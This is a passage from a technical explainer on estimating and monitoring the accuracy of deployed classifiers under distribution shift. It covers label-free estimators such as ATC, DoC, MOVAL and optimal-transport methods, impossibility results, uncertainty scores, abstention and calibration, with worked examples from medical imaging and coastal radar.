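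The team's own detector briefly retrains the model's final layers to contradict the model's earlier answers on the new cases while still getting a set of labelled old cases right. If this is unusually easy, the detector raises an alarm. It raised no alarm on the income data and caught most of the harmful shifts, though its performance depended on which of two models it monitored. But it raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches of records used to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, even though accuracy on those records rose by 2.3 points.

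There is a simple reason why better engineering won't fully fix this. Suppose each input has one right answer that doesn't change, and let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Then

new error − old error = P_new(M) − P_old(M).

Only movement into or out of M affects accuracy. A hospital could double its share of teenage patients without reducing the model's accuracy if the model is as accurate for teenagers as for everyone else. Without labels, nobody can tell which new inputs fall in M, so a detector also reacts to changes that don't affect accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* uses this argument to show that no monitor of this type can raise alarms for all harmful changes and only those.

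The opposite failure is worse. A concept shift, such as the lowered speed limit, can leave the inputs unchanged, so a detector finds nothing. Even if the second hospital had flagged 60% of its patients, as the first did, its accuracy could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

Some monitors are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one with guarantees for both detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones, but these hold only under assumptions about the shift and the labels. The paper's definition of deterioration also requires the inputs to have changed, so the monitor isn't meant to catch cases where only the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. An input alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is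 still accurate.

### Weaker assumptions

The theorem rules out a method that works for every conceivable shift, but label-free estimates may still work on the shifts that actually happen, and some do well on standard benchmarks. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) argues that anyone who relies on such a track record implicitly assumes that whatever made the method work before will hold next time, and compares this to Hume's problem of induction.

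*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) gives some evidence of how far real shifts depart from the textbook ones. It analysed 680 replications of social-science experiments at 65 sites. Adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics, which would be enough under covariate shift, did not account for all the differences between sites. But the remaining, hidden shift was often no larger than the visible one when both were measured on a common scale. If that held for medical models, a hospital could use the visible change to judge how much hidden change to allow for. This is a large assumption, because the laboratories were trying to run identical experiments, and Jin and colleagues warn against extending the pattern to sites that recruit differently. A revised disease definition is even further from their setting, since it can change the labels a lot without changing the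 inputs.

Another approach is to calculate accuracy under a range of assumptions. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, did this with a model that predicts death within ten years of heart surgery. They allowed the odds of death for patients with the same characteristics to differ between the old and new populations by a factor e^η, where η = 0 means covariate shift. Nobody can estimate η without outcomes, so they chose a range that corresponded to death rates between half and twice the original 18.6%. This let the odds differ by a factor of about 0.4 to 3.5.

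The estimated Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Giving every patient a 50% risk would score 0.25, so the model could have been useful or worse than that baseline. Data from more unlabelled patients wouldn't have narrowed the range much.

Knowing the new prevalence would narrow the range of possible accuracies, even without a model of the shift. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) uses that number to fix the equivalent of η. Suppose the second hospital knows from a disease registry that 10% of its patients are ill. At best, all 100 ill patients in 1,000 are among the 360 flagged, and accuracy is 74%. At worst, none of them are flagged, and accuracy is 54%. This range excludes the 83% obtained by assuming covariate shift. If the registry figure were 35%, however, the range would be much wider,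 from 29% to 99%.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, relax the assumption differently. In their "sparse joint shift", the labels and a few input features may change together, while the other features keep their old distribution for any given combination of label and changed features. For example, a disease might become more common among the old and rarer among the young, while blood results for ill 80-year-olds follow the same distribution as before. Label shift and some covariate shifts are special cases. They prove that unlabelled data then identify the new joint distribution, provided that the unchanged features differ enough between labels. That condition can fail if more than half of the features may change.

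Rosenfeld and Garg settle for an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old cases and contradict it on new ones. If the critic happened to be right about everything, the model's error would have risen by exactly

(disagreement on new cases) − (disagreement on old cases).

The method then assumes that the model's error rate rises from old cases to new ones by no more than its rate of disagreement with the critic does. If that holds, then with high probability the model's error rate on new cases is at most its error rate on old cases, plus the rise in disagreement, plus a margin for sampling error. With 5,000 old cases, 5,000 new ones and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points.

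The limit held in almost every case across a wide range of image benchmarks, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Unlike importance weighting, it doesn't need the old cases to cover the new ones. But it relies on an assumption that Rosenfeld and Garg themselves describe as equivalent to the limit, apart from the sampling margin, so the good benchmark results are the main reason to believe it. The critic also has to be trained well. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that poor training can underestimate the disagreement, which produces a limit that looks tight but may be false.

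The method also assumes that the same rule links inputs to labels in both populations, which excludes concept shift. If the rule changes but the inputs don't, no critic can disagree more on the new cases than on the old, and the limit is just the old error plus the margin. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives a bound that includes concept shift, but one of its terms is the change in P(Y|X), which can't be measured without labels from the new population.

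*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that needs no assumption about the kind of shift, because it combines a few true labels with the model's own predictions. If doctors at the second hospital checked the diagnosis in 20 randomly chosen flagged patients, they would expect about 15 to be ill under covariate shift and about five under label shift.

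## How do label-free estimates work, and how close do they get?

If the second hospital can't check even 20 diagnoses, it has to estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs. It needs an unlabelled batch of new cases and a validation set of labelled cases from the old conditions that the model didn't train on. The model gives every case in both sets a confidence score. No method works for every kind of shift, so each common method assumes something about how confidence scores relate to mistakes in the new conditions.

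### Four estimates for the same ten cases

Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Cases | Confidence scores | Average | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | .99 .97 .95 .93 .90 .85 .80 .70 .60 .55 | 82.4% | 8 of 10 |
| New | .98 .94 .91 .88 .82 .75 .64 .61 .57 .52 | 76.2% | unknown |

The simplest estimate, average confidence, is the mean score on the new cases, which is 76% here. It is right on average if the model is calibrated on those cases. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) proved in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, under the same condition, its standard deviation is at most 0.5/√n for a batch of n cases.

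Accuracy on a single batch can still differ from the estimate. If the model is calibrated, each answer is like the toss of a coin with its own bias, and the variance of the number of correct answers is the sum of s(1 − s) over the scores s. For the ten new cases that sum is 1.56, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 around the expected 7.6 correct answers. With the same mix of scores, accuracy would typically differ from the estimate by about four percentage points in a batch of 100 cases and about two in a batch of 500. Kivimäki and colleagues note that researchers had mostly tested these methods on thousands of cases at once, whereas a monitoring team often has only hundreds.

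The model in the example was slightly overconfident on the validation cases, with an average score of 82.4% and an accuracy of 80%. Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for this. Its simplest version subtracts the fall in average confidence, 6.2 points, from the validation accuracy, which gives about 74%. This assumes the model is exactly as overconfident on the new cases as on the validation cases. A more elaborate version uses regression on artificially corrupted copies of the training data to learn how much accuracy falls when confidence falls.

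When a model was overconfident before, the simple form of DoC beats average confidence as long as the overconfidence stays above half its old value. It does worse if the overconfidence drops below half or turns into underconfidence. For example, if overconfidence shrank from 2.4 points to 2, average confidence would be off by 2 points and DoC by only 0.4. Kivimäki and colleagues write that the simple form can win only if the model becomes even more over- or underconfident than before, but that condition is stricter than necessary.

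Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their impossibility proof, counts cases instead of averaging scores. It sets a threshold so that the share of validation cases scoring above it equals the validation accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimated accuracy. In the example, the model got eight of ten validation cases right, so the threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.70, say at 0.65. Six of the ten new cases score higher than that, so the estimate is 60%. The eight validation cases above the threshold needn't be the eight that the model got right. ATC assumes only that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the accuracy in the new conditions, so it can work with scores that aren't calibrated.

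With so few cases, the result depends heavily on where in the gap the threshold falls. A threshold of 0.605 fits the validation cases just as well and gives 80%. With thousands of validation cases, the result would vary much less.

Agreement methods need a second model, which developers train separately in the same way. The estimated accuracy is the share of new cases on which the two models give the same answer, so if they agree on seven of ten cases, the estimate is 70%. To see why this can work, suppose that, of all the models that repeated training runs could produce, a share q would call a particular lesion a melanoma and the rest would call it a mole. Two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is also the true probability of melanoma, a randomly drawn model is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which also equals 2q(1 − q).

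Agreement methods also assume calibration, but of the whole set of trained models rather than a single one. If every training run produces the same mistakes, the models agree completely and the estimated accuracy is 100%.

The four estimates run from 60% to 76%, and the twenty scores alone can't show which is closest. If the model were calibrated on the new cases, ATC's estimate would be too low. ATC counts all four cases below the threshold as mistakes, although a calibrated model would get two or three of them right. It also counts all six cases above the threshold as correct, which overlooks any mistakes among them. These two errors cancel out on the validation set, but the new batch has more low scores, so the first error outweighs the second. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated calibrated scores with a growing share of hard cases, and ATC's estimate fell steadily further below the true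 accuracy. Their mixture implies a gap of about three points by the end, when accuracy had dropped from about 90% to 84%.

Real neural networks usually become overconfident in new conditions. Average confidence then overestimates accuracy, and ATC's lower estimate can be closer.

### When one diagnosis is rare

In their basic form, all of these methods make the same correction for every diagnosis. That causes errors when some diagnoses are rare, because a network trained mostly on moles tends to be overconfident when it answers "mole" and underconfident when it answers "melanoma".

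Suppose a model calls 900 of 1,000 lesions moles, with an average confidence of 92%, and 90% of those calls are correct. It calls the other 100 melanomas, with an average confidence of 62%, and 80% of those calls are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 89%, so the scores look perfectly calibrated overall. At a specialist clinic, the model might call half of the lesions melanomas. If confidence and accuracy for each label stay the same, overall accuracy is 85%, but average confidence is only 77%.

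In October 2026, Li and colleagues released MOVAL, a tool that makes a separate correction for each answer the model can give. One method it can use is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, so a constant above 1 lowers the confidence. MOVAL fits one constant to the validation cases that the model classified as moles and another to those it classified as melanomas. It can also fit separate offsets for DoC or separate thresholds for ATC. In the example, MOVAL lowers the scores for "mole" by 2 points and raises those for "melanoma" by 18, which makes the estimate for the specialist clinic correct.

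Probabilities for each diagnosis also make it possible to estimate measures other than accuracy. Let p be the corrected probability that a lesion is a melanoma. Then

precision = (sum of p over lesions called melanoma) / (number called melanoma)

sensitivity = (sum of p over lesions called melanoma) / (sum of p over all lesions)

F1 = 2 × (sum of p over lesions called melanoma) / (number called melanoma + sum of p over all lesions).

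If the 100 lesions the model calls melanoma have an average p of 0.8, about 80 of them are melanomas. If the other 900 have an average p of 0.05, the model has missed about 45. This gives an estimated precision of 80%, sensitivity of 80/125 = 64% and F1 of 71%. MOVAL tunes its corrections separately for each measure so that the estimate matches the real value on the validation set.

The sensitivity estimate depends on small probabilities spread over many lesions. If the 900 had an average p of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the number missed would double and sensitivity would fall to 47%. MOVAL estimates these small probabilities crudely, by dividing the remaining confidence equally among the other diagnoses. With seven diagnoses, a lesion called a mole with 70% confidence gets 5% for each of the other six, including melanoma, regardless of the network's own output for melanoma.

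MOVAL estimates AUC, another name for AUROC, by estimating the true and false positive rates at five thresholds and calculating the area under the resulting curve. The paper's printed formula for the true positive rate divides by the number of cases above the threshold, which gives precision instead. The AUC estimates therefore need more caution than the others.

The recommended version of MOVAL is an ensemble that averages the corrected probabilities from three estimators. Some of these replace the highest probability with another score, such as entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Li and colleagues chose a different set of three for each task and measure. If they used the test results to choose, the ensemble's scores make it look somewhat better than it is.

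### How MOVAL did on medical images

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks. Two involve everyday photographs, with some categories made artificially rare. The other four are classifying skin lesions and outlining the heart, the prostate and brain lesions on MRI scans. For outlines, F1 measures the overlap between the model's outline and the true one.

The paper reports 6,572 test settings, but these cover only 449 distinct conditions. The total includes each condition once for every measure, plus many repeats with less validation data or different training. In 421 of the conditions, software had altered the images, for example by adding noise. Only the other 28 involve a real change of hospital, collection or scanner.

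In the three classification tasks, the ensemble's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, 36% less than the best existing method's 4.9. For outlines, the ensemble roughly halved that method's error in estimating F1, from 7.1 to 3.4 points for the heart and from 16.1 to 7.7 for the prostate and brain together. These averages include both real and artificial changes. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for the real changes only.

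| Task | Measure | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 other collections | Accuracy | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| | Sensitivity | 44.4 | 24.9 | 23.0 |
| | F1 | 52.6 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| | Precision | 24.1 | – | 18.7 |
| | AUC | 20.2 | – | 14.7 |
| Heart, 4 other sites | F1 | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| | Sensitivity | 11.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Prostate, 5 other datasets | F1 | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
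| | Sensitivity | 11.6 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Brain lesions, 12 other scanners | F1 | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |
| | Sensitivity | 52.4 | 35.6 | 29.3 |

The heart and prostate results are good, and so is the accuracy estimate for skin lesions. MOVAL's error for skin was 43% lower than that of the best existing method, ATC after temperature scaling, which was off by 6.9 points. Treating each diagnosis separately explains only part of that improvement. Plain ATC was off by just 4.9 points when it used energy, a score calculated from the network's raw outputs, instead of the highest probability.

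The other skin results are poor. An average error of 23 points in sensitivity means that a model that catches 60% of a disease's cases could easily get an estimate of 37% or 83%. A plausible reason is that the mix of diagnoses differed between the source collection and the test sites. Melanomas made up 11% of the source images, but 20% to 31% at six of the seven test sites and under 1% at the seventh. The rarest diagnosis, a harmless growth called dermatofibroma, also had only about 35 validation images, while Li and colleagues suggest about 60 per class for stable results.

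The brain scan results show how misleading artificial tests can be. The F1 estimates were off by 2.1 points on scans altered by software, but by 25.5 points on scans from 12 real scanners that the model hadn't seen. One individual estimator was off by only 16.8 points on the unseen scanners, but a hospital without labels couldn't have known to prefer it.

Separate corrections also help less with changes in disease frequency than the specialist-clinic example might suggest. In one test with everyday photographs, the new batch contained only the two rarest of ten categories. Separate corrections reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, still far too large to be useful.

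Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in equipment and imaging procedure, and they say it works best when the patients, the frequency of each disease and the definitions of the diagnoses stay much the same. They recommend checking a small labelled sample if the estimated performance is below what the hospital needs, the estimated disease frequencies have changed a lot, or different confidence scores give very different estimates.

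### Rough seas

Weather can change conditions within hours, and in a radar study from November 2026, Zang and colleagues tested label-free estimates under such changes. They used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, made over three days in seas from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, to distinguish ships and buoys from clutter, the echoes of the waves. They then estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70 recordings.

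Most of these 560 deployments went well, so a plain average would hide failures to notice a bad detector. The study therefore grouped the deployments by their true error rate and gave each group equal weight. The average errors of the estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Target or clutter | Four target types or clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Importance weighting by score | 32.0 | 36.0 |
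| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence-based methods did worst where the detectors had failed most, which is when an operator most needs a warning. The detectors had stayed confident while getting many echoes wrong.

Optimal transport, the approach that Zang and colleagues propose, uses an additional fact, how common each kind of target is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 echoes come from a target. In rough seas, a detector reports only 20 targets, and has 99% confidence in every answer. Average confidence puts the error rate at 1%. But if there are really 100 targets, at least 80 of the echoes that the detector called clutter must be targets. The method assigns 100 "target" labels and 900 "clutter" labels to the echoes in whatever way contradicts the detector's outputs least, then averages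 the remaining mismatch. Here that gives

(920 × 0.01 + 80 × 0.99) / 1,000 = 8.8%.

The version with a threshold works like ATC. It counts the outputs whose mismatch exceeds a limit set on the validation data, so a few extreme ones can't dominate the average.

This works only if targets are as common as they were in training. If their share doubled to 200 in 1,000, the method would report an error rate of at least 10% even for a perfect detector. In the study, two of the four target types were steel buoys and another was a simulated target added to the recordings, which probably helped keep the mix steady. In a hospital, the mix of cases changes during flu season. The method can also miss errors that cancel out, such as 80 missed targets and 80 false alarms, which leave the totals unchanged.

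### Is ATC still the best?

When Garg and colleagues introduced ATC in 2022, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It is still more accurate than average confidence and DoC in most of the tests by Li and colleagues and by Zang and colleagues, but it is no longer the most accurate method.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared about ten methods, including ATC, DoC, average confidence and agreement, on image benchmarks. Their own method, FRAP, had the lowest average error, at 6.5 points. COTT, an earlier method that uses optimal transport with a threshold, was next at 6.7.

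FRAP supplements the tested model's predictions with those of CLIP, a large general-purpose model that matches images with text. It first rescales CLIP's scores to roughly the same spread as the tested model's. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the tested model's answers fit the mixture. As in ATC, a threshold set on labelled validation data turns this fit into an error rate.

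FRAP is partly an external check because CLIP learned from other data, but CLIP helped little. FRAP was only 0.2 points better than COTT, which uses no outside model, and with another general-purpose model in place of CLIP, its error was 7.3 points, worse than COTT's. FRAP had the best result on only six of the 18 test sets. CLIP might help even less with medical images or radar echoes, which are very different from the data in these benchmarks.

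### Asking only whether accuracy fell

A hospital may only need to know whether a model's accuracy has fallen by more than it can tolerate, rather than the exact accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test for such a drop.

The developer first calculates 12 signals from the model's outputs for each case in a labelled set, including the highest probability, the entropy and the gap between the two leading answers. The developer then fits a logistic regression to predict from these signals whether the model's answer is right. For each later case, the regression estimates the probability that the answer is correct, without needing a label.

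The filter averages these probabilities over a labelled test set and over the user's unlabelled batch, and starts from the assumption that

average for the user's batch < average for the test set − m,

where m is the largest acceptable drop. If the data are strong enough to reject this at the 5% level, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". Dolin and colleagues put the burden of proof the other way round in their monitoring test, where a model counts as acceptable until the labels show otherwise.

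The test statistic is the one from Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

t = (user average − test average + m) / √(s²_user/n_user + s²_test/n_test).

Here s is the standard deviation of the estimated probabilities and n is the number of cases. Suppose the averages are 0.82 and 0.85, both standard deviations are 0.2, and the hospital accepts a drop of five points. With 1,000 cases in each group, t is 2.2 and the model passes the filter. The same estimated drop with 200 cases in each group gives a t of 1.0, which is inconclusive.

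The filter comes with a guarantee that it will wrongly clear a model at most 5% of the time, but the guarantee has a demanding condition. It requires the user to know how far the estimated probabilities are off, on average, in both groups, and to adjust the margin:

adjusted m = m + (overestimate on the test set) − (overestimate on the user's batch).

If the probabilities are right on the test set but ten points too high on the user's batch, a margin of five points becomes −5, so the user's average must be at least five points higher than the test average before the filter can clear the model. Measuring the overestimate on the user's batch requires labels from the user. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. But a sample of 100 cases can leave an uncertainty of up to about four points when accuracy is near 80%, and the same labels also measure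 the model's accuracy directly.

Pouget and colleagues used no such correction in their experiments, so the results show how the filter behaves without its guarantee. In the largest experiment, which set m to zero, a model sorted satellite images by land use, with batches from different years and regions. The filter never cleared the model in the roughly 8,400 runs where accuracy had fallen by more than three points. It wrongly cleared about 2% of the unsuitable batches from new conditions, below the 5% target. The figure was about 3% on images of genetically altered cells.

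These results are encouraging, but a filter that never cleared anything would also catch every drop. With m at zero, the filter clears a batch only when there is enough evidence that accuracy is at least as good as before, and it often returned "inconclusive" for batches where accuracy had risen by up to three points. It cleared more than 80% of batches only when accuracy had risen by over three points, and all of them only above six. A hospital using this setting would get little reassurance about a model whose accuracy hadn't changed. A positive margin would make such models easier to clear, but it would also let small drops through. The nearly 29,000 runs also reuse the same 46 batches and three trained models in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than that many independent runs would be.

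Pouget and colleagues limit the method to covariate shift and average accuracy. They say it doesn't address safety-critical uses where each answer has to be good.

### How large a drop would show up?

The average errors above imply a rough limit on how small a drop in accuracy a method can detect. If a method's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 3.9 points, as for MOVAL's accuracy estimates on skin lesions, means a standard deviation of about 4.9. To keep false alarms to 5%, a hospital would raise an alarm only if the estimated drop was more than 8 points. Accuracy would then have to fall by about 12 points for the alarm to go off four times out of five.

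For FRAP, whose average error is 6.5 points, the corresponding drop is about 20 points. For the best radar method, with an error of 2.2 points, it is about 7 points, as long as the mix of targets stays the same. These limits are probably optimistic for methods whose errors tend to go in one direction, such as average confidence.

MOVAL would therefore probably detect a drop as large as the 16.5-point one between Vienna and Barcelona, but FRAP might not. Both would usually miss a drop of 4.8 points, the level at which Nguyen and colleagues counted a shift as harmful. Drops in other measures would be harder to detect. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.07 in Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, while MOVAL's AUC estimates for skin lesions were off by an average of 0.15.

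Another way to judge these errors is to count the labeled cases needed for an equally accurate estimate. If a model is right about 80% of the time, an accuracy estimate from n randomly chosen labeled cases has a standard deviation of 40/√n points. An average error of 3.9 points is then about as good as checking 67 cases, and one of 6.5 points about as good as checking 24. For a sensitivity near 50%, an average error of 23 points is roughly what a doctor would get by testing the model on three or four confirmed melanomas.

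A random labelled sample also stays valid under concept shift, unlike these estimates. If a hospital can follow up a few dozen patients, it should do that first. The label-free estimate is most useful in the weeks before those results come back, and for systems that don't get labels quickly, such as the radar.

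## Can a model tell which of its predictions to distrust?

To choose which of today's photographs a dermatologist should check, a hospital needs a score for each photograph, not just an estimate for the whole batch. The score should tend to be lower when the model's answer is wrong. Researchers get such scores from the model's output probabilities, disagreement between models, the input's distance from the training data, and how stable the answer is when the input changes.

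### How the scores work

A classifier network finishes by computing one number, a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(answer j) = exp(z_j) / (sum of exp(z) over all answers).

Suppose a network gives a lesion logits of 3 for mole, 1 for melanoma and 0 for anything else. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the highest, 84%, is the softmax confidence. Training penalizes a network most when it gives the correct answer a low probability. If similar-looking lesions had different diagnoses, the network minimizes the penalty by spreading its probability between them, so confidence should be low where mistakes are likely. But training doesn't control confidence on inputs unlike the training cases.

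Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 would change the probabilities above to 63%, 23% and 14%. Such scaling can correct calibration, but it hardly changes which cases score lowest, and with only two possible answers it never changes how the cases rank. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested it on three networks that sort small photographs into 100 categories. Calibration improved, but the networks were barely better at choosing which answers to withhold. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved that choice the most.

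Developers build such a group, called a deep ensemble, by training the same design several times with different random starting values and the data in a different order. The networks give similar answers where training data are plentiful, because they all have to fit those data, but they may disagree where data are sparse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) measures the disagreement by adding up the variance of the networks' probabilities for each answer.

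Bayesian methods extend this idea to every possible setting of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They give each setting a probability based on how well it fits the data, then average the predictions, with more probable settings counting for more. Calculating this exactly is impractical for large networks, so a common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times on the same input and switches off a random selection of its neurons each time.

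Distance-based scores use features, the activations in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance from a case with features f to a category with average features μ is the square root of

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where Σ records how the features vary in the training data. A given difference counts for more in a direction where training cases vary little. The score is the distance to the nearest category. A simpler version measures the distance to, say, the 100th-nearest training case. A large distance means that the developers have little evidence of how the network behaves on such cases.

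Stability scores measure whether a model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure* (Marcu, Costea and colleagues, 2026) presents models that recognise what a person is signalling with their body. Some of the models also forecast the person's next movements. The team fed each forecast back to the model, classified the result, and repeated this ten times. The score is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

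They also derived the probability that n matching answers are correct:

1 / (1 + f_r⁻ⁿ + 1/(f_r · f_g)).

Here f_r is how strongly the classifier favours the right label over its main rival, and f_g is how strongly the forecaster favours movements of the right kind. If both are 2, the probability is 57% after one step and just under 80% after ten, and never exceeds 80%. A model that misreads a greeting as "go away" may forecast more "go away" movements and then consistently label them "go away". The proof also assumes that the steps are independent given the true signal, which is doubtful when each forecast builds on the previous one.

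### Noise or lack of knowledge?

A low score can have two causes. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data. If half of all lesions that look a certain way are melanomas, collecting more photographs of them won't show whether the next one is a melanoma. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between photographs and diagnoses, so more data or a better model can reduce it.

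Researchers often use entropy to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble's predictions. Entropy is 1 bit for a 50:50 choice and 0 for certainty. Suppose two networks both give a lesion a 50% chance of being melanoma. The average prediction and each network's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. For another lesion, one network gives 99% and the other 1%. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits count as epistemic uncertainty. A biopsy would help with either lesion, but more training photographs would probably help only with the second.

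It is unclear how well the split works in practice. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, found that the epistemic part rose as the climate moved away from the training conditions, while the estimated noise sometimes fell. According to the study, the epistemic part can signal a harmful covariate shift but isn't designed to predict the resulting errors. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble wasn't reliably higher on unfamiliar data after accounting for a single network's uncertainty.

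### What abstention gains

A hospital can set a threshold on any of these scores and pass cases that fall below it to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases the model still answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose the ten validation cases used earlier to compare accuracy estimates have scores from 0.99 down to 0.55, with the two mistakes at 0.93 and 0.60.

| Coverage | Mistakes among the answers | Risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
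|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% | 11% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 13% | 0% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Passing the two lowest-scoring cases to a doctor cuts the risk from 20% to 13%. Passing on four more raises it to 25%, because the model had answered those four correctly and its confident mistake remains. A cautious hospital could thus create more work for its doctors and end up with less reliable automatic answers.

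A perfect ranking would remove every mistake at 80% coverage, but no score can do that if some outcomes are random. Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap between real and perfect curves widened when images were corrupted or, in a cancer-detection task, came from a different hospital system.

### Which score finds the most mistakes?

Softmax confidence is the simplest score, yet it is hard to beat. Shin and Kim (2026) compared 20 scores on five image classifiers in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They tested each classifier under 77 shifts: 75 artificial corruptions, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, and one of drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on three of the classifiers.

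| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore (distances to categories) | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearest training cases | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY (softmax plus distance) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing at identifying wrong predictions, because a model isn't necessarily wrong about an unusual case. Shin and Kim also found that most of the information distance gives about the categories is already in the softmax confidence, so combining the two helps little.

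CANARY, their own method, removes the main directions in which the features vary. It uses the remaining directions to measure how far a case lies from training cases of the predicted category, then combines this distance with softmax confidence. It matched or beat softmax alone on the risk-coverage curve in 382 of 385 tests. But the average gains in AUROC on the classifiers above were small, from 0.001 to 0.009, with the largest gain where softmax was weakest.

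Shin and Kim point out that small changes in 767 of 768 feature directions leave ViT-B/16's softmax confidence almost unchanged. The same is true of any single smooth score, including their own, so it doesn't explain why one score should work better than another.

A smaller test without distribution shift had a similar result. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), softmax confidence separated a 93%-accurate image classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance. Combining confidence with entropy and distance gave 0.881, which was worse than confidence alone. The experiment used only one trained network and a simple distance measure.

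Disagreement within an ensemble is a better sign of changed conditions than a single network's confidence. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) artificially degraded 271 brain-tumour scans. Severe blur raised the disagreement among three networks by 31%, while a single network's confidence barely changed. But as the damage got worse, disagreement became less useful for locating the mistakes within each scan.

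A model that can detect unfamiliar data may still be unable to rank its predictions by reliability. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026) tested a system that recognises human movements on footage from real gyms. Softmax confidence separated the gym footage from the original data with an AUROC of 0.94, and disagreement among three networks did so with 0.98. Softmax confidence may have dropped just enough to separate the two datasets, but within the gym footage it was high whether the answer was right or wrong, so users couldn't rely on it to decide which answers to withhold.

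### Calibration after a shift

An ensemble's probabilities also stay closer to its actual accuracy, although they can still be far off. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on small photographs and tested them on clean and severely corrupted images. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when cases are grouped by confidence.

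| Method | Clean: accuracy | Clean: calibration error | Corrupted: accuracy | Corrupted: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 3.4 points | 55.8% | 32.3 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1 points | 57.8% | 25.1 points |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7 points | 57.5% | 20.6 points |

The ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, so testing it on those alone would not have revealed its 20.6-point calibration error on corrupted ones. It was right on fewer than 58% of the corrupted images, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on them was about 78%.

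In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested calibration under real changes in the data instead of artificial ones. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, with shifts that included new scanners, patient populations and tissue stains. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models. Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, also improved calibration.

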